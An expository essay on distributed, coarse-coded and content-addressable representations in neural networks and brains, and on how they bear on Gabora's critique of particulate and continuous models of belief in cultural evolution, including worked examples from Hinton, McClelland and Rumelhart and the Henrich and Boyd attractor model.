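# Distributed and content-addressable representations in neural networks and brains, and how they differ from particulate and continuous models of belief

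## Local, distributed and content-addressable storage

In a distributed representation, a network of simple elements, such as biological or artificial neurons, stores each item as a pattern across many elements, and each element helps represent many items. A content-addressable memory can retrieve a whole item from part of it, much as a few notes can bring back a song. Psychologists and computer scientists developed both ideas in research on neural networks, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s.

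In 2011 the psychologist Liane Gabora applied the ideas of distributed and content-addressable storage to the study of cultural evolution, the field that asks how ideas and customs change as people pass them on. Some researchers in that field modeled a belief as a discrete unit that a person either holds or lacks, and others as a quantity that can take any value on a scale. Gabora argued that a belief is neither, because of how brains store information. Her argument uses a few terms from network research.

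### Units, weights and patterns

A neural network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number that corresponds roughly to how strongly a neuron is firing. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how much one unit's activation affects another's. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard scheme, in which a unit multiplies each incoming activation by its connection's weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into its own activation, for example by squeezing it into the range between 0 and 1. The network learns through changes to its weights.

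A network can therefore hold information in two places, its current pattern of activity and its connection weights. A person thinking about Paris has a pattern of activity that stands for Paris. An hour later, when the same person is filling in a tax form, that pattern is gone. They still know about Paris, but that knowledge is now held only in the weights. Rogers and McClelland (2014) hold that long-term memory contains no copies of past mental states, in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, a retrospective on the two-volume 1986 work that brought such models into the study of cognition. An experience changes the weights, and remembering it means rebuilding, partially and imperfectly, the pattern that was active at the time.

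In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the 1986 work, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton described a small network that links the sight of a rose to its smell. Four units represent the sight of an object and four its smell, and every sight unit connects to every smell unit, which makes sixteen weights. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The learning rule, derived from a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. After enough presentations of the rose, each weight is +0.25 where the two units agree in sign and −0.25 where they differ. The sight alone then produces the smell, because each smell unit receives four contributions of size 0.25 with the correct sign, which add up to +1 or −1. If one sight unit is inactive,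 the other three still produce the smell pattern at three-quarters strength, with every sign correct.

The same sixteen weights can also learn a steak, with sight (−1, +1, −1, +1) and smell (−1, +1, +1, −1). The steak's weights simply add to the rose's:

| | Sight unit 1 | Sight unit 2 | Sight unit 3 | Sight unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell unit 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smell unit 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
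| Smell unit 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Smell unit 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each sight still produces its own smell at full strength. Half the weights are now zero because the two associations changed them in opposite directions, and the other half contribute equally to both associations, so no weight stores only the rose. This works because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated (multiply them element by element and the products sum to zero). McClelland and colleagues note that the Hebb rule can learn a whole set of associations only under that condition. Similar items need subtler learning rules, and they affect each other more.

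### A unit for each item, or a pattern for each item

The simplest way to represent a set of things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*, another 1986 chapter, and acknowledge that it makes it easy to see what each part of the network stands for. Adding a new item to a local network requires a spare unit that already has suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each randomly connected to ten thousand others, the chance that any unit connects to all six units in a given set is about one in a million. A distributed network doesn't need a spare unit, because small changes to many weights can make a new pattern stable. These changes can build up over many occasions, so there need be no single moment when the network acquires a concept.

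Their definition of a distributed representation requires both that many units represent each item and that each unit helps represent many items, but people often use "distributed" with only one of these in mind. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, separates the two using a 1991 analysis by the philosopher Tim van Gelder. In the weaker sense, an item is distributed if many units represent it, even if those units represent nothing else. This protects against damage, since losing one unit has little effect. In the stronger sense, the same units or weights represent several items at once. Van Gelder had already made this sharing the essence of distributed representation in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), and called it superposition. (Researchers on artificial networks now mostly use that word for a narrower case, in which a network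 stores more features or items than it has dimensions, in overlapping patterns.) Sharing comes in degrees, since two items may have few units in common or nearly all.

The dispute about beliefs depends on whether different beliefs share neurons. A belief spread over a thousand neurons that store no other belief could still be as discrete as a gene.

Items can also share units for different reasons. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares ways of encoding sixteen objects, made up of four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each object. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape needs eight. In this code a red square and a red circle share a unit because both are red, so what is learned about one carries over to the other. A dense code needs only four on-off units, since four binary digits have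 sixteen combinations, but an overlap between two objects' patterns need not reflect a shared colour or shape. Learning about red squares may therefore carry over to an object that has nothing in common with them. Olah argues that these strategies compete for the same representational space. If so, people who credit distributed representations with both sensible generalisation and extra capacity are combining the benefits of two different codes.

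### Lookup by address and retrieval by content

A conventional computer stores each item at a particular address and needs that address to retrieve it. People can recall an item from a partial description of its content, even when part of the description is wrong. Given "an actor, intelligent, a politician", an example from Hinton and colleagues, many people find the answer at once (in 1986 it was presumably Ronald Reagan). A computer can imitate this by going through every record, keeping an index of which records have which property, or calculating the address from the content (hash coding). But indexes and hash codes depend on accurate cues. If any part of the cue may be false, a mismatch no longer rules a record out, and the computer has to search everything it holds for the best overall fit.

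In a distributed network, the cue is part of the pattern to be recalled. It switches on some of the units, these affect the others through the weights, and the activity settles into a stable pattern, called a network attractor, that completes the cue. Until then the item has no location, because, as Hinton and colleagues put it, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere".

Retrieval by content does not require distributed representations. McClelland and colleagues describe a network that stores facts about 27 members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own unit, connected to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. When the units for "Shark" and "in his twenties" are activated, the unit for Ken, the only man who fits both, becomes the most active of the men's units. It then activates the units for his other details. The network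 still retrieves the right man if the cue contains a wrong detail, unless that detail makes the cue match someone else better. Anyone who explains changes of belief by both content-addressability and distribution therefore needs to show what each contributes.

### Gabora's argument

Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, starts from genetics. Genes are particulate, meaning that parents pass them on as discrete units, which preserves variety in a population. If inheritance worked like mixing paint, black and white would give grey, and the original colours would be lost. A red flower crossed with a white one may have pink offspring, but the genes stay separate, so red and white flowers return in later generations. Memeticists, who hold that ideas spread as gene-like units called memes, conclude that memes must be particulate too. Critics such as the anthropologist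 Scott Atran reply that mental representations are graded and can blend, and some modellers have accordingly represented a belief as a number between zero and one.

Gabora grants that the discrete view is partly right, since a neuron either fires or does not, but an idea involves a great many neurons. Each neuron responds most to one small feature and somewhat less to similar ones, which is called coarse coding. For example, a neuron that prefers lines at 90 degrees also responds, less strongly, to a line at 91. Ideas that share features therefore activate some of the same neurons, so one idea can bring another to mind even if the person encountered them years apart and never noticed a connection. The person may then revise one in light of the other. Recall reconstructs an item rather than retrieving a stored copy, so the memory carries traces of whatever has happened since.

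Gabora argues that beliefs change because they are distributed and content-addressable, and that explaining this change does not require a continuous scale. In her view, models built on this principle can retain diversity, as particulate models do, and capture gradations, as continuous models do. They can also begin to capture what happens to ideas when people think them through, combine them and discuss them.

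The claim about storage is standard network theory, and the rose and steak example supports it on a small scale. Extending it to culture has less support. Gabora's example is her own computer model, which *EVOC* (Gabora, 2013) describes as a society of neural-network agents that invent ideas for actions and imitate their neighbours' actions. Each agent has six limbs, and each limb can be still, up or down, which allows 729 actions. The activations inside an agent's network can vary by degrees, but the program converts them into one of three positions per limb before any neighbour can observe them, so agents transmit only discrete actions. Their actions improve over time, which is a real result about invention and imitation, but the model provides little evidence about two overlapping beliefs in one head. Gabora also assumes that items stored in overlapping regions share features, which is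 true of Olah's eight-unit code but can be false of the dense one.

### What can happen to a belief

When a person or network holding one belief-like state takes in another that overlaps with it, the two may blend into an intermediate state from which neither can be recovered. McClelland and colleagues describe a network that repeatedly sees the same pair of patterns, with a little random noise each time, and learns the average but loses the variations. Blending is useful in this case because the variations are only noise. Alternatively, the first state may change gradually while remaining recognisably the same belief. Or it may persist intact and be recalled after the second has been learned, as a network can still recall the smell of a rose after learning the smell of a steak.

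A single answer is often not enough to tell which of these has happened. McClelland and colleagues also report on a network that learned English past tenses. After mastering some irregular verbs, it met more regular ones and began to produce forms like "camed", a mixture of "came" and the regular ending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more training corrected errors of this kind. The odd form, which looks like blending, doesn't show by itself whether "came" had survived in the network or had to be learned again.

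Whether a representation is distributed may be a separate question from whether it is discrete or continuous. Rogers and McClelland have separate tenets that representations are distributed and that they are graded and continuous. A pattern over many units is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and two such points can be arbitrarily close together, which sounds like the continuous view with many scales instead of one. But Hinton and colleagues worked out the efficiency of coarse coding for units that are either on or off, so a distributed code can have discrete parts. They also warned against treating distributed representations as a rival to more abstract schemes such as semantic networks, which link whole concepts. They preferred to see them as one way of implementing such schemes that also has some unexpected properties.

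If that is right, the discrete/continuous distinction is about the values a belief can take, while the local/distributed distinction is about how the belief is stored. A belief might be all-or-nothing in someone's reasoning even though the neurons that store it also store many others. Gabora's argument therefore also requires that distributed storage change how beliefs behave, enough that neither particulate nor continuous models can describe the result.

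## Models that treat beliefs as discrete units or as points on a scale

Gabora's argument holds only if both particulate and continuous models fail, so its strength depends on what the best versions of each can do. Researchers have developed particulate models much richer than the meme and continuous models much richer than a single number between zero and one. They have also found conditions under which a continuous model behaves almost exactly like a particulate one.

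### Discrete units

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where his examples included tunes and catchphrases. According to the anthropologist Robert Aunger, Dawkins wanted a second example of a replicator, meaning anything that brings about copies of itself, to show that Darwinian evolution doesn't require genes. Aunger says he wasn't trying to found a field. A successful replicator has to last long enough to produce copies, produce many of them, and produce them accurately. Accuracy is the hardest of these for ideas. If every retelling changes an idea a little, a good version may be gone before it can spread.

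Susan Blackmore, one of the main defenders of memes, argued that they exist by definition as long as people imitate each other and pass on information of some kind. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, objects that replication means perfect copying, so passing on "information of some kind" isn't enough. In *The Electric Meme* (2002), Aunger proposed, more specifically, that a meme is a state of some neurons that can induce the same state in other neurons. Because this is a claim about how brains store ideas, distributed storage threatens it more directly than other versions of memetics.

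In 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published particulate models in which each person has either trait A or trait B, and p is the share of people with A. *Model 6*, a teaching simulation by Alex Mesoudi, follows their approach and starts with a table of the probability that a child adopts A, given the traits of both parents. Suppose that two A parents always have an A child, two B parents never do, and mixed couples have A children half the time. The share of A among the children is then p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. In a large population, a rare belief therefore stays rare without disappearing, and any child who adopts it adopts it in full. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added other influences in 1985, including a tendency to adopt the majority's trait, which can keep a population stable even when individuals often misread each other.

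These models describe who holds which belief and are compatible with almost any account of what happens inside a person's head. They fit best where the options are separate, with nothing in between. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) gives the example of parents choosing a baby's name from those already in use.

The modellers used continuous traits as well as discrete ones. Henrich and Boyd point out in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002) that 19 of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's book have continuous traits, and that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave one of their book's five chapters to such models. Gabora cites both books as examples of particulate modelling, but this describes only part of each.

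### Points on a scale

Critics of memes base their objections on how people communicate. Scott Atran argued in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) that people rarely transmit cultural information accurately, because they constantly change what they pass on. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *An Epidemiology of Representations*, likewise denies that communication works like a photocopier. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) illustrates this with a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound, but nobody can observe a meaning, so the child must work out from a few examples that the word covers all dogs and no cats.

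Some changes of this kind are hard to describe without a scale. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, imagine a stew that becomes popular in a foreign country. Each cook slightly alters the proportions of the ingredients, mostly without noticing and mostly toward the local cuisine, until people have a different recipe in mind. A model that only counted how many people "have the recipe" would not show this change.

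The simplest continuous models assume that people average their opinions with those of others. In a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, the group converges on a single opinion. Mesoudi's *Model 8* simulates this kind of blending for any continuously varying trait, with examples including handaxe length and political orientation.

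Averaging destroys variety quickly. Suppose half of a large population holds the value 0 and the other half holds 1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25. Now everyone pairs up at random, and both partners adopt the midpoint of their values. This halves the variance, because the average of two independent values with variance V has variance V/4 + V/4, or V/2. After one round, a quarter of the population is at 0, half is at 0.5 and a quarter is at 1, with a variance of 0.125. After ten rounds, the variance is 0.25 divided by 1,024, or about 0.0002, and nearly everyone is within 0.04 of the middle. No one still holds either original view to pass on. If people had instead copied a random partner outright, the variance would have stayed close to 0.25. Variety disappears faster when learners average over more people, because averaging k people divides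 the variance by k.

This is the paint-mixing problem from genetics, and modellers have several ways around it. One is to add random error. If each learner's error has variance E, the population's variance V settles where V/2 + E = V, at 2E. People then stay different from each other, but the differences are new and the original two views are still lost. Another is to account for the fact that people don't meet at random. The philosopher William Wimsatt argues that simple blending models leave out local groups, which slow the loss of variation. A third is to assume "bounded confidence", meaning that people average only with those whose opinions are already close to theirs. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues and, separately, Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause introduced this assumption in the early 2000s. In Deffuant's version, if people ignore anyone more than 0.2 away, opinions that start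 evenly spread between 0 and 1 typically end up in two separate clusters, and the differences within each cluster disappear.

Continuous models can also do without averaging. In another of Henrich and Boyd's models, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, for example the best arrow-maker. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but the copies vary with a spread β, so a few turn out better. Average skill then changes at each step by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners. Although no two people have exactly the same skill, average skill rises if the group is large enough. If α is five times β, this takes at least 84 learners. The paint-mixing argument therefore applies only to continuous models that use averaging.

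### How a scale can produce two types

Henrich and Boyd wrote their paper against Atran, Sperber and the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who had argued that discrete models were inappropriate because mental representations are rarely discrete and people reconstruct them instead of copying them. Sperber had added that these reconstructions tend towards certain versions of an idea, called cultural attractors, which are different from network attractors. In their first model, Henrich and Boyd accept these premises and work out what follows.

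In the model, each person's belief about what governs the moon is a number x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the moon is a conscious being whose goals and moods explain its colour and movements. At x = 1 it is a big rock that obeys the laws of physics. At each step, people watch how someone else behaves, infer that person's belief, and adopt what they infer. They systematically err toward the two extremes, which are easier to think than anything in between. If the other person's x is below a threshold m, the learner infers x − b₀x, which is closer to 0. If it is above m, the learner infers x + b₁(1 − x), which is closer to 1. The numbers b₀ and b₁ measure the strength of the two attractors, 0 and 1.

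With both set to 0.5 and m at 0.6, each learner ends up half as far from the attractor as the person they learned from. Two chains of learners, one starting with a person at 0.5 and the other with a person at 0.7, develop like this:

| Learner | Chain from 0.5 | Chain from 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting person | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| First | 0.250 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.925 | 0.800 |
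| Third | 0.063 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Fourth | 0.031 | 0.981 | 0.950 |

Inaccurate copying pushes the successors of the two starting people apart, whereas averaging would have put both people at 0.6. The copying also becomes more accurate over time, because a learner who observes someone at exactly 0 or 1 copies that value without distortion. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than the original. After enough copies of copies, the page is completely black, and the machine then seems to work perfectly.

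The other part of the model is a choice of whom to learn from. A person with belief x has weight 1 + s·x, so if s is 0.05, people are 5% more likely to learn from someone at 1 than from someone at 0. Believers in the rock might be more successful, for example, or simply more prominent. To combine the two effects, Henrich and Boyd use the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

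Here w is a person's weight, Δx is the difference between what a learner infers and what the other person believed, and a bar means an average over the population. The first term on the right is the effect of preferring some people as sources, and the second is the effect of learners distorting what those people believe. The equation holds whether or not beliefs are discrete or copied accurately.

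Henrich and Boyd then apply the equation separately to the people on each side of m. For those below it, the result is

w̄₀ Δx̄₀ = −b₀x̄₀ + s[Var(x₀) − b₀E(x₀²)]

If s is much smaller than b₀, the second term hardly matters, and the group's average shrinks towards 0 by a fraction of about b₀ at every step. By the same reasoning, the average of the upper group rises towards 1. After a few steps almost everyone is near 0 or 1, so the average belief in the whole population is roughly p, the share of people in the upper group. From then on distortion has almost no effect and only the weights matter. They are 1 for people at 0, 1 + s for people at 1, and 1 + sp on average, which gives

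Δp = p(w̄₁ − w̄)/w̄ = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp)

The middle expression is the standard equation for competing discrete replicators. The two processes run at different speeds. With b at 0.5, attraction removes 97% of the distance to the nearest extreme in five steps. With s at 0.05, each step multiplies the odds of holding the rock belief by only 1.05, so the belief takes about 53 steps to spread from 40% to 90% of the population.

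Henrich and Boyd checked the approximation by simulating 200 people whose beliefs started evenly spread, with the same values of b, s and m. The two groups' averages moved quickly to 0 and 1. In a single run, the population's average followed the replicator equation with some random variation, and the average of ten runs followed it closely. Chance could also lead everyone to end up at 0, which was more likely with a smaller population, weaker selection or a higher threshold. By a standard approximation from population genetics, one believer among 200 with a 5% advantage would succeed only about one time in ten. Acerbi and Mesoudi ignore this effect of chance when they say that in this model a single person on the favoured side is enough for that side to win.

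Henrich and Boyd conclude that anyone who believes each topic has more than one strong attractor can't consistently reject discrete models. Their mathematics supports this, given their assumptions. Genetics has the opposite mismatch between levels, since genes are discrete but a trait that depends on many of them, such as height, varies continuously. Whether a population contains distinct types is therefore weak evidence about whether individual beliefs are discrete.

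### What the result depends on

In this model, learners don't copy x accurately, but they always end up on the same side of m as the person they learned from, so the side behaves like a gene. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that real attraction is probabilistic. Learners tend to move towards an attractor, but some will move away and may end up at the other one.

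Suppose that one in a hundred of the people who learn from a believer in the rock come away believing in a living moon, and that nobody makes the opposite mistake. With s at 0.05, the rock belief then levels off at 79% of the population instead of taking over. If five in a hundred make this mistake, the rock belief dies out. Claidière and Sperber are right that attraction and selection can both affect the outcome, whereas in Henrich and Boyd's model selection alone decides which belief wins. But this example still has two types of believer, and p still describes the population well, so the objection weakens the claim about selection much more than the claim about discreteness.

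Their other main objection, in Acerbi and Mesoudi's account, is that Henrich and Boyd placed the most imitated belief exactly at an attractor. If people most admire a mixed view of the moon, at 0.7, those who learn from its holders infer 0.85, and the next learners infer 0.925. The population converges on 1, even though nobody was especially trying to copy that view.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber themselves used discrete types when they later sketched a formal model of attraction. In one example, the word "data" has a Latin-sounding and an English-sounding pronunciation. Each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But each Latin-sounding use also leads to four English-sounding ones, because the English version fits the language better, while each English-sounding use leads to only 0.1 Latin-sounding ones.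 The English version starts at one use in a thousand and settles at 86%. Transformation produces the whole change, and no speaker has to use a sound halfway between the two. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, researchers now commonly accept that both selection and attraction can play a role, but disagree about how much each contributes. That disagreement has little to do with whether beliefs are discrete.

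### What an intermediate value means

Gabora makes a different objection to the moon model, which is that people's ideas usually become more complex and nuanced over time, whereas in the model they become simpler. Gabora also argues that nobody has beliefs like Henrich and Boyd's example of an intermediate one, that emotions might control 23% of the moon's colour and the refraction of light the other 77%. Henrich and Boyd repeated this example with Richerson in *Five Misunderstandings about Cultural Evolution* (2008), the paper that Gabora's "five clarifications" answer. The first misunderstanding it lists is the idea that discrete models are useless because mental representations are rarely discrete.

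The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Henrich and Boyd also find such beliefs odd and therefore expect learners to turn them into something else. Their other example is more ordinary. Sharecropping contracts in Illinois overwhelmingly split the crop either equally or with two shares for the landowner to one for the farmer. Contracts within a community are much alike even though the quality of the land varies widely. Here x is a person's idea of a fair share, and a farmer can easily think of one and a half shares to one, but people seem to prefer whole-number ratios. So intermediate values are realistic for some beliefs and strained for others.

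The 23% example can also lead readers to confuse what a person believes with how confident they are. Henrich and Boyd's x describes what a person believes, such as that moods control 23% of the moon's colour, which someone could believe with complete certainty. Gabora's objection applies only to numbers of this kind. Being 23% confident that the moon has moods is ordinary uncertainty about a definite claim, and the right evidence could move that confidence to nearly 0 or nearly 100% without changing the claim.

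Averaging the content of two people's beliefs blends them, but averaging their confidence does not. DeGroot's model was originally about probabilities, which are degrees of confidence. If a person who is sure the moon is alive and a person who is sure it is a rock average their confidence, they both become undecided, but they still understand both claims and could return to either. If they average the content instead, they both become sure of a third claim, and if they forget where it came from, they can't recover the first two. A survey that had both people mark a point on a line might get the same answer, 0.5, in either case. A belief's content can also be all-or-nothing while confidence in it varies continuously, so whether content is discrete is a separate question from whether confidence is.

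Gabora's point about complexity is harder to answer with a single number. An x of 0.5 could describe someone who thinks physics controls the moon's movement while its mood controls its colour, or someone who thinks the moon is alive on some days and a rock on others. Henrich and Boyd, who give both examples, acknowledge that the moon example would need a vector (a list of numbers), but say that their qualitative results would stay the same. With separate numbers for movement, shape and colour, the first person might be at (1, 1, 0), where each part of the belief is at an extreme but the average of the three is not.

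A vector looks much more like a pattern of activity over many units, and it can capture a good deal of nuance. But all three of these numbers are about the moon, so changing them doesn't affect what the person thinks about comets or the tides. A modeller could add effects on those other beliefs by hand, one connection at a time. In a distributed network, these effects arise from the shared weights, and their size depends on how much the patterns overlap.

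## How coarse coding represents one item with many units

A unit with broad tuning responds to many different things, so it takes part in many patterns, and those patterns overlap more. Hinton and colleagues showed in 1986 that a network of such units can be more precise than a network of specialised units, provided that items vary along more than one dimension.

Coarse coding gets its precision from combinations of units. A language model that writes text in lines of limited width has to track the length of the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) identified ten features (patterns of activity inside such a model) that each respond to a range of lengths. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so if both are active, the line has between about 45 and 55 characters. Brains represent space in a similar way. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture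 Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes, each place cell in the hippocampus fires in one region of an animal's surroundings, and the combination of active cells gives the animal's location.

### Why larger zones give finer positions

Suppose 100 on-off units must represent the position of a dot in a 100-by-100-millimetre square. A local code divides the square into a ten-by-ten grid and assigns one cell to each unit. A dot that moves straight across the square passes through ten cells, so the network can distinguish ten positions along the line.

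Each unit now has a circular zone with a radius of 10 mm, centred at a random point, so the zones overlap. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its zone, and the set of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The dot's path crosses every zone whose centre lies within 10 mm of it. Those centres lie in a strip 20 mm wide and 100 mm long, which is a fifth of the square, so the path crosses about 20 zones. The dot enters and leaves each zone once, so the set of active units changes about 40 times.

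With a radius of 20 mm, the strip is 40 mm wide and the path meets about 40 zones, which makes about 80 changes. The network now registers a movement of 1.25 mm on average, although each zone is 40 mm across. (These figures ignore the edges of the square. Some zones stick out past them, which reduces the counts to about 37 and 67.)

In a space with k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section is proportional to r^(k−1), where r is the radius of the zones. With n units, the accuracy a is therefore

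a ∝ n·r^(k−1)

Hinton and colleagues define accuracy as the number of different codes that a point produces as it moves a standard distance. In one of their examples, the edge of an object in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius of each unit's zone multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, whereas doubling the number of units only doubles it. With a local code, accuracy in k dimensions grows only as the kth root of the number of units, so doubling it in six dimensions takes 64 times as many units.

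Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* explains the result in terms of boundaries. Each on-off unit creates a boundary between the points that switch it on and the points that don't. Distinguishing many small regions takes a lot of boundary, and a large zone has more boundary than a small one. For example, three overlapping grids whose cells each cover a three-by-three block of small cells can identify every small cell if the grids are offset from one another. Each grid needs a ninth as many units as a code with one unit per small cell, so the three together need a third as many.

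In one dimension, r^(k−1) equals 1, so widening the zones doesn't improve accuracy. A zone on a line is an interval, which has two ends however long it is. Gabora's example is one-dimensional because its neurons respond to the angle of a line. It shows how similar items come to share neurons, which is what her argument needs, but not why a brain would benefit from the sharing. To show that, the example would need neurons that respond to several properties at once, as real visual neurons often do.

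### Noisy neurons

Hinton and colleagues assumed that units are either on or off and never make mistakes. Real neurons respond by degrees and somewhat unpredictably, so a small change in their activity may be only noise. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, analysed this case using Fisher information, which sets a lower limit on the average squared error of any unbiased estimate made from the neurons' activity. They too found that the effect of tuning width depends on the number of dimensions, k. For neurons that fire independently and have the same tuning width σ in every dimension, Fisher information is proportional to σ^(k−2).

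The table compares the effect of doubling the width in the two analyses. For noisy neurons, accuracy here means one divided by the smallest possible typical error, and it equals the square root of Fisher information.

| Dimensions | Accuracy of noiseless on-off units | Accuracy of noisy graded neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | × 0.7 |
| 2 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 3 | × 4 | × 1.4 |
| 6 | × 32 | × 4 |

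Widening the tuning has two opposing effects, which explain both columns. It makes each neuron less informative, in proportion to σ, but brings in more neurons, in proportion to σ^k. Without noise, each additional boundary contributes fully, so accuracy scales as σ^k/σ. With noise, the neurons' errors only partly cancel, so accuracy grows with the square root of the number of neurons and scales as σ^(k/2)/σ. The 1986 result therefore holds with noise only in three or more dimensions, and in a weaker form.

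The best tuning width also depends on which property the neurons are meant to encode. Wilke and Eurich (1999), in *What Does a Neuron Talk About?*, allowed a different width in each dimension and found that the most accurate code for one property has narrow tuning for that property and broad tuning for all the others. Narrow tuning makes each neuron informative about the property, while broad tuning in the other dimensions keeps enough neurons active. The narrow tuning must still be wide enough to avoid gaps between neighbouring neurons' ranges.

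The best tuning width also depends on other assumptions. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that when the stimulus space is finite, narrow tuning is best in one and two dimensions, while in three or more there is an optimal width. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, concluded that there is no general answer, because the best width depends on how the noise in different neurons is correlated. So efficiency favors overlapping patterns in many situations, but it doesn't guarantee that brains always use them.

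### Which property belongs to which item

The 100 units could instead be divided into 50 for horizontal position and 50 for vertical. This code distinguishes 50 positions along a line, more than the circles of radius 10 mm do. But it fails when there are two dots. Dots at the top left and bottom right switch on the units for top, bottom, left and right, and so do dots at the top right and bottom left. This is called the binding problem, because the active units indicate which properties are present but not which ones go together.

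The problem can arise even with one item at a time. Hinton and colleagues consider three-letter strings that begin with w or l, continue with i or e, and end with g or f, where only "wig" and "leg" count as words. Suppose that a decision unit has one weight for each letter and should switch on only for words. The weights for "wig" and for "leg" must each add up to more than the unit's threshold, while those for "weg" and for "lig" must each add up to less. But together the two words contain the same letters as the two non-words, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and no set of weights can work.

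The solution is to add units for combinations of properties, which Hinton and colleagues call conjunctive units. Units for "wi" and "le" are enough here. The circular zones are conjunctive too, since each stands for a combination of horizontal and vertical positions.

Giving every combination its own unit would soon require too many units, but one conjunctive unit can serve several combinations. *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, by Cer and O'Reilly, gives an example with three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for each colour and shape, can't distinguish a red triangle and a blue square from a blue triangle and a red square. Adding one unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle resolves this ambiguity and the eight others like it.

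The savings in units grow quickly as objects gain properties. If objects have 32 properties with 16 possible values each, and four objects are present at once, a network would need about 10³⁹ units to dedicate one to every combination. An ideal binary code needs 512 units. Cer and O'Reilly present this as a lower bound and acknowledge that a network with fixed weights might not reach it. They also trained a network to rearrange three items as instructed, using a third of the possible cases. It made two errors on 138 new cases, so networks can learn at least some useful conjunctive codes without a designer choosing the combinations.

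Some researchers have proposed that brains solve the binding problem through timing instead. The neurons for "red" and "triangle" would fire together, and those for "blue" and "square" would fire together at a different moment. Cer and O'Reilly object that a neuron receiving all four signals would get the same total input whichever pairs fired together, so it would need another mechanism to distinguish the pairings. If conjunctive units do this, the timing adds little.

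### Crowding and neighbouring items

Coarse coding increases accuracy but reduces resolution, the ability to tell apart nearby items that are present at the same time. If several dots fall inside the same zones, many different arrangements of dots switch on the same units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that the diameter of a zone should roughly equal the distance between the items present. By this rule, in the 100 mm square, circles of radius 20 mm suit about six dots at a time, and circles of radius 10 mm suit about 25. The grid locates a single dot least accurately, but it can represent dots in all 100 of its cells at once.

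In the simplest networks, coarse coding also works well only if the right response to an item is close to the average of the right responses to its neighbours. This is because a pattern's effect is the sum of its active units' effects, and nearby items share most of their units. In the example with 20 mm circles, a dot falls inside about 13 zones, and moving it by 1 mm changes less than one of them on average. To respond in opposite ways to the two positions, a network would have to rely on that small difference.

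This condition usually holds for spatial tasks, but it is much less safe to assume for beliefs. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may look almost identical, and someone who averages what they know about the two risks being poisoned.

### From zones to sets of items

A zone is a set of nearby points, but a unit can also stand for a set of items with no spatial order. The active units then identify whichever item belongs to all their sets. If one unit stands for pets, another for predators and a third for animals that purr, the three together identify a cat, though none stands for cats alone. Hinton and colleagues call the properties these units represent microfeatures. Giving a set its own unit is useful if membership in that set implies something about membership in others, as purring implies fur, because the weights can then encode the connection.

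The network that learned English past tenses, and produced "camed" while learning, used coarse-coded units to represent sounds. It represented more than 45,000 possible sequences of three sounds with 460 units, according to Rosenfeld and Touretzky's *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties* (1988). One unit responded to any sequence of a stop such as "k", then a voiced consonant or long vowel, then a nasal such as "m". Similar-sounding words shared units, which helped the network handle verbs it had not been trained on.

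Rosenfeld and Touretzky analyze codes that give each item an arbitrary set of units. In these codes, as in Olah's dense code, items that share units need not be similar, and Rosenfeld and Touretzky treat the overlap as a nuisance.

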